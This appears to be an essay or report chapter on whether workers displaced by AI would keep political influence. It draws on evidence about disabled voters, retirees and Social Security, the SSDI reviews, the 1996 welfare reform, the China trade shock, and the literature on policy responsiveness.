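In *Disability and Voter Turnout in the 2022 Elections*, Schur, Kruse and Ameri (2023) found no turnout gap between employed people with and without disabilities. They think employment helps disabled people take part in politics.

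| Turnout in November 2022 (%) | With a disability | Without a disability |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| Not employed | 49.9 | 54.3 |
| Aged 35–49 | 34.6 | 51.4 |
| Aged 65 and over | 60.0 | 69.6 |

The table is weaker evidence for the value of work than it looks. Disabled people with jobs tend to have milder conditions than those without. They are also probably older than other workers, and older people vote more, which could hide a turnout gap between disabled and non-disabled workers of the same age. Across the whole population, the turnout gap between disabled and non-disabled people was 1.5 points, but it rose to 6.4 points after Schur and colleagues adjusted for age and other characteristics. The gap of nearly 17 points among people aged 35 to 49 is more relevant to displaced workers, though it includes disabled people who have jobs.

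### How retirees became powerful

Retirees are the best evidence that people can have political influence without jobs. They can't strike, and most pay little or no payroll tax, yet presidents who have tried to cut retirees' benefits have mostly failed.

In the 1950s, older Americans took part in politics less than younger people did, according to *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of Andrea Louise Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003). Social Security, the public pension program, then covered only some of them and paid little. As it grew, it helped make them more active by giving them an income, free time to follow politics, and a large stake in what Congress did. It also turned people who had little in common except their age into a group that parties could court and AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, could recruit. When politicians threatened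 the program, its recipients defended it, which preserved the income that helped them stay active.

The strongest evidence for this account comes from differences among retirees. *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell, 2002) reports that in 1992 the poorest fifth of older people got 82% of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth got 18%. Rich people are normally more active in politics, but poorer retirees were more likely than richer ones to write to officials about Social Security. If older people were active only because they were experienced, educated or well off, the richer ones should have written more.

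In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting Social Security benefits for people who retired early. Older people flooded Congress with letters, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the cut. Campbell, in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, cites this and the defeat of President George W. Bush's plan to privatize part of the program. But retirees didn't win everything. In 1983, with the program close to running out of money, Congress delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months and began taxing some recipients' benefits. The largest cut, an increase in the retirement age, applied only to people then about 45 or younger, who were not yet retired or organized as retirees.

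### What displaced workers would lack

Like retirees, displaced workers would have time, and many would depend on the government for money. They would find it harder to reproduce retirees' other advantages.

Retirees can say that they paid for their pensions. Campbell thinks this removes the stigma that discourages people on other benefits from demanding more. A displaced worker could say the same about unemployment insurance or SSDI, but not about a new program for workers replaced by AI. A young person who never found a job would not have paid in at all.

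Almost everyone expects to grow old, so workers have a reason to protect retirees' benefits. They have less reason to protect benefits for displaced workers, because few people expect to be displaced permanently. AI could change this if office workers, managers and programmers all came to see themselves as likely to be displaced next. A program for displaced workers might then have tens of millions of supporters who still have jobs.

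Retirees also have a political advantage over displaced workers because there are more of them and they tend to stay retired. People aged 65 and over make up nearly a quarter of the US population aged 16 and over, and far outnumber the 7.4 million people displaced between 2023 and 2025. Most displaced workers find new jobs, and then probably stop thinking of themselves as displaced. An organization for them would keep losing members, starting with the most employable. If AI made displacement permanent, displaced workers would be easier to organize, but only because they had worse prospects of finding work.

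Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers hurt by imports, is a discouraging example. Congress let it lapse for newly displaced workers in July 2022. Its potential recipients didn't yet know they would need it, and no wave of protest like the one in 1981 followed.

Whether recipients organize depends on more than program design. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* examines Old Age Assistance, a New Deal program for poor older people, and finds that it mobilized elderly Republicans, which reduced Franklin Roosevelt's vote in Republican-leaning counties. So a program restricted to poor people can also lead its recipients to vote, possibly against the party that created it.

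### The disability reviews of the early 1980s

Disability recipients have less economic leverage than almost any other group, because the government has judged them unable to work. In 1980 Congress ordered regular reviews of whether people on SSDI were still disabled. The Reagan administration started the reviews early and conducted them strictly. Over the next three years, the Social Security Administration decided to stop the benefits of nearly half a million people. Many had serious mental illnesses, and about 200,000 won their benefits back on appeal.

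Federal judges ruled that the agency couldn't stop someone's payments without evidence that the person's health had improved, but the agency often applied these rulings only to the people who had sued. State governments, whose staff carried out the reviews, also began to resist. By 1984 about half of the states had stopped removing people or were using different standards, some on their governors' orders and others because of court decisions. Congress then wrote the requirement to show medical improvement into law, with no votes against it in either chamber.

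Disabled people won because other people acted for them. Their own votes can't explain this outcome, since fewer than 3 million disabled workers were on SSDI and turnout among people too ill to work was probably low. Recipients had a legal right to appeal, so one person with a lawyer could challenge a rule that affected thousands. Governors had a financial reason to object, since people who lost federal benefits turned to state and local aid. Newspapers reported on recipients who had died or killed themselves after losing their benefits, and few politicians wanted to defend the cutoffs.

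This is good evidence that people without economic leverage can sometimes get a government to reverse itself. But the reversal took three years, and many people went without income in the meantime. It also depended on judges, governors and reporters who were willing to help.

### The welfare reform of 1996

Welfare recipients had no comparable success. Until 1996, Aid to Families with Dependent Children guaranteed cash to poor families, most of them headed by single mothers. The reform that President Clinton signed that year replaced this guarantee with fixed grants to states, required recipients to work, and limited how long they could receive cash. The number of families on the replacement program halved between 1997 and 2001 alone, according to *Effects of Welfare Reform on Women's Voting Participation* (Dave, Corman and Reichman, 2016).

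Recipients lost despite their numbers. About 4.4 million families were on welfare in 1996, more than the number of disabled workers on SSDI in the early 1980s. But most individual recipients were children, and many voters thought the mothers should be working. Campbell's chapter also describes how caseworkers asked intrusive questions and seemed free to decide what recipients got, which taught recipients that speaking up was useless. That may have kept some from organizing, though poverty and caring for small children would have been enough to do so.

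The two groups also faced different opponents. In the 1980s, officials removed people who judges believed were still protected by the law. In 1996, Congress changed the law, so recipients no longer had an entitlement that a court could enforce. Polls showed wide support for the reform, so Congress was responding to the public when it cut these families' benefits. Legal rights can protect people who have no economic leverage from the officials who run a program, but they offer little protection from a legislature that has voters' support.

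Dave and colleagues found that the reform made low-income women more likely to vote. They measured how turnout changed among unmarried mothers with no more than a high school education after their states changed the rules. To remove other influences, they subtracted the change among similar women who were unlikely to need welfare, such as unmarried women without children. They estimated that the reform raised the mothers' turnout by about four percentage points, or a tenth of its earlier level. The effect was larger in states with stronger work incentives, and it appeared to come through employment, education and income.

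This is some of the best evidence that getting a job makes people more politically active. But work probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Even if the reform moved a fifth of these women into jobs, which is a generous assumption, work would have had to raise turnout among those who got jobs by 20 points to account for all of it. That is nearly three times the drop that Aytaç and colleagues associate with losing a job. Fewer humiliating visits to the welfare office may account for some of the rest. The higher turnout came after the women had lost their guaranteed benefits, and it didn't restore those benefits.

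### Getting noticed after the China shock

Voters in places that lost jobs to Chinese imports did attract politicians' attention. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi compared congressional districts and counties by their exposure to the imports in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020). More exposed areas moved toward the Republicans in presidential elections, and their residents watched more Fox News. Moderates lost ground in Congress, as exposed districts where most residents were white became more likely to elect conservative Republicans and those where most belonged to minorities tended to elect liberal Democrats.

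In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same economists calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if Chinese import competition had grown half as much. That assumes nothing else in the campaign would have changed. The three states were so close that many other things could also have tipped them.

Both parties then turned against free trade with China, and in 2018 and 2019 Donald Trump imposed tariffs that were supposed to bring back jobs. Voters in the protected areas had won the policy that politicians promised them. But *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2024) found that the tariffs didn't noticeably raise employment in the industries they protected, and that other countries' retaliation eliminated jobs, mainly in farming. Even so, people in the protected areas became more likely to vote for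 Trump.

Government payments didn't make up for the lost income. In their 2013 study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that each additional $1,000 of import exposure per worker raised transfers such as disability and medical benefits by about $58 per person, while household income fell by almost $500 per working-age adult. Only about 23 cents of the $58 came from Trade Adjustment Assistance.

These places had political advantages that people displaced by AI might lack. The job losses were concentrated in particular districts, some in swing states that decide presidential elections. Clerical workers who lose jobs to AI will be spread across the country, so few members of Congress will represent a district where they dominate. Most residents of the exposed areas also still had jobs, so their votes don't measure the influence of people outside the labor force.

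### How people react to AI so far

Research on AI and political behavior mostly concerns people who fear losing their jobs, not people who have lost them. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes a study in which researchers from LMU Munich and the University of Vienna told some participants in the United States and Britain that AI replaces jobs. Those participants then expressed less trust in democratic institutions. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* reports that people who believed this also took less part in debates about the future of technology. This resembles the withdrawal that Rosenstone found after job loss, except that it begins while people are still employed. The researchers think that telling people AI's course isn't fixed could counteract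 this withdrawal, much as blaming politicians made unemployed people in the 2016 experiment more willing to vote.

Fear of replacement may also make some workers want more redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026) uses a survey in Denmark, India, Britain and the United States that sorts workers into four groups by what they value in a job. In Britain, workers who valued community and those who valued status held more left-wing economic views the more strongly they believed AI would take their jobs. The difference was small for community-minded workers, at 0.12 standard deviations. The analysis compares five political attitudes across four groups, so about one of the twenty results would be expected to look significant by chance.

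*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* finds that Western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution and more likely to favor the mainstream right. But many of these workers may expect to gain from AI. A well-paid consultant who uses it every day, for example, has little reason to ask for higher taxes. If AI began to replace these workers, their views could change quickly.

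In the United States, AI exposure is higher in Democratic-leaning areas. Brookings cites research in which Democrats were more likely to work in exposed jobs, and counties with more job postings for AI skills tended to vote more Democratic. Many of these counties are large and safely Democratic, so angry voters there might change fewer seats than voters in Wisconsin factory towns did.

### Does policy follow ordinary people's wishes?

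People can lose political influence only if they have some to begin with. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed national policies from 1981 to 2002. For each policy, they estimated what people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of income wanted, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the policy within four years. Once they accounted for the preferences of high-income people and interest groups, the preferences of middle-income people made almost no difference to whether a policy was adopted.

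If that is right, most workers have little influence over policy even while employers need them, so losing their jobs can't reduce that influence much. That would seriously weaken the argument that governments respond to ordinary people because of their economic leverage.

But the result is less stark than it sounds, because rich and middle-income people usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. The political scientist Omar Bashir argued that Gilens and Page's statistical model would have trouble detecting middle-class influence even if it existed. When two groups' opinions move together, a model can easily attribute to one group the influence that both had.

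Ordinary people can also get what they want because richer people happen to want it too, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence." This coincidence would protect displaced workers only while their interests overlapped with those of people who still had influence. The overlap could shrink if AI made owners much richer and left other people dependent on taxes the owners paid.

Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed this literature in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*. Most studies found that policy followed the preferences of richer people more closely, in Europe as well as the United States, but the size of the difference depended a good deal on how researchers set up their models. These findings suggest that governments respond somewhat to ordinary people and more to the rich.

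These studies don't isolate the effect of having a job because they sort people by income. A retired teacher on $30,000 a year belongs to the same group as a cashier on $30,000. If policy follows that group's wishes less closely, the cause could be low turnout, a lack of money for campaigns, weak organization or views that most other voters reject. People without jobs are more likely to have several of these disadvantages at once. Measuring the effect of employment itself would require comparing working and non-working groups with similar incomes, turnout and organization.

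Retirees come closest to such a test, and they do well without working. But we can't infer from their success what would happen if hardly anyone worked. Younger workers pay for retirees' pensions and expect to collect pensions themselves, so retirees have always had allies whom employers and the government still need.
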